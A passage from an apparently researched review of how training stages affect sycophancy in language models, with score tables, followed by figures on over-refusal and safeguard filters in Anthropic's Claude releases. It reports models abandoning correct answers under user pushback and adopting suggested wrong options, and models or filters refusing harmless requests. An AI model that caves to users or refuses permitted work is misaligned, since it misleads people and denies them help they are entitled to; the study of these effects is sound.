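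The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally firm. If the user also named a wrong option, the later versions adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came with the original question.

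### Which stage makes models sycophantic?

In the versions that Yao and colleagues tested, the models began giving in to objections when developers trained them on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training with DPO then reduced this behavior in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. DPO also increased it in OLMo 3 in Blank and colleagues' experiment.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue more strongly that the main cause comes earlier. They ran three tests on three models over the course of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer as the user's rebuttals escalate. A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues measures agreement with a user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as excessive validation in replies to personal questions. The table gives the scores in percent.

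| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
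| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change over all nine was only about 0.3 points. The largest increase late in training, nearly 12 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training. Reinforcement learning also uses penalties, so penalties could still raise the score even if preference training doesn't.

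The two studies report conflicting results for base models. On SycEval, all three base models abandoned correct answers more often than the models trained from them, whereas the base models that Yao and colleagues tested rarely changed their answers after a bare objection. The rebuttals in SycEval include arguments and citations, and the models must write free-form replies, which base models write poorly. This difference in method could explain the conflict. It may also explain why OLMo 3 gained only 3 points on SycEval during DPO but 20 in Blank and colleagues' test, which used short objections.

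Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal pattern that they had linked to sycophancy. Example answers and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. The researchers take this as further evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy. The comparison is weak for DPO because the contrast within each pair matters more than the average. The chosen responses activated the pattern slightly more than the rejected ones in all three models, and such differences can add up over a whole dataset.

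Preference training may also have influenced the example answers, because other models that had already been through it wrote many of them. A model trained to copy these answers could pick up the effects of those models' penalties without receiving any itself.

In theory, preference training could cause sycophancy because people often prefer agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimizing a learned reward increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. If training multiplies each answer's odds by e for each extra point, agreement rises to 40%. A model that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%, and if corrections score higher, agreement falls. The effect of preference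 training therefore depends on how often the model already agrees and which answers the reward favors, which is consistent with the mixed results in open models.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. A developer would have to know which user claims are false, because applying the penalty to true claims would discourage warranted agreement.

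### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal raises a similar problem, since developers want models to refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reports tests of both with requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the table, "safe" is the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply didn't facilitate the harm. The last two columns are for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where the model also receives standing instructions that include safety guidance.

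| Model | Harmless refused, model alone | Safe, model alone | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Safe, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |

On claude.ai, over-refusal fell from 0.59% in Fable 5 to 0.34% in Fable 5.1, while the safe share stayed the same. Without the instructions, over-refusal was already close to zero, and the safe share dropped by more than two points. An earlier pair of models shows the same trade-off. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6, but had a safe share of 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6.

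In both cases, most of the drop in safety came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related details meant to reduce harm. For example, it once declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

Other topics show much less of a trade-off. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without instructions refused 0% of harmless requests and handled 99.90% of harmful ones safely. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 0% and 99.30%. So a model can reliably refuse harmful requests with very little spread of refusal to harmless ones, at least on single requests like those tested. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations without the instructions and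 94% with them.

These figures don't show how Anthropic narrowed the spread. The system card describes the later training only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Matched harmless examples, weaker penalties or a more capable base model could each have contributed. Claude.ai's instructions also change the model's behavior without changing its weights, and they may differ between releases.

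A score of 0%, like a score of 100%, can hide a gradient. Harder harmless requests might still show that refusals become more common close to the harmful ones. The scores also can't be compared across many releases, because the tests change. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that 98.76% of Claude Opus 4.1's responses were safe, but it had not yet added illegal drugs as a category.

Users may also encounter refusals that training didn't cause. Anthropic runs separate filters around its models, and switched them off for these tests. The filters were on when outside testers tried Fable 5 at its launch in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that about 8% of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's tasks were passed to an older model, and that another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude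 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. A tester who saw only the replies could have mistaken that change for a narrower spread of training penalties.
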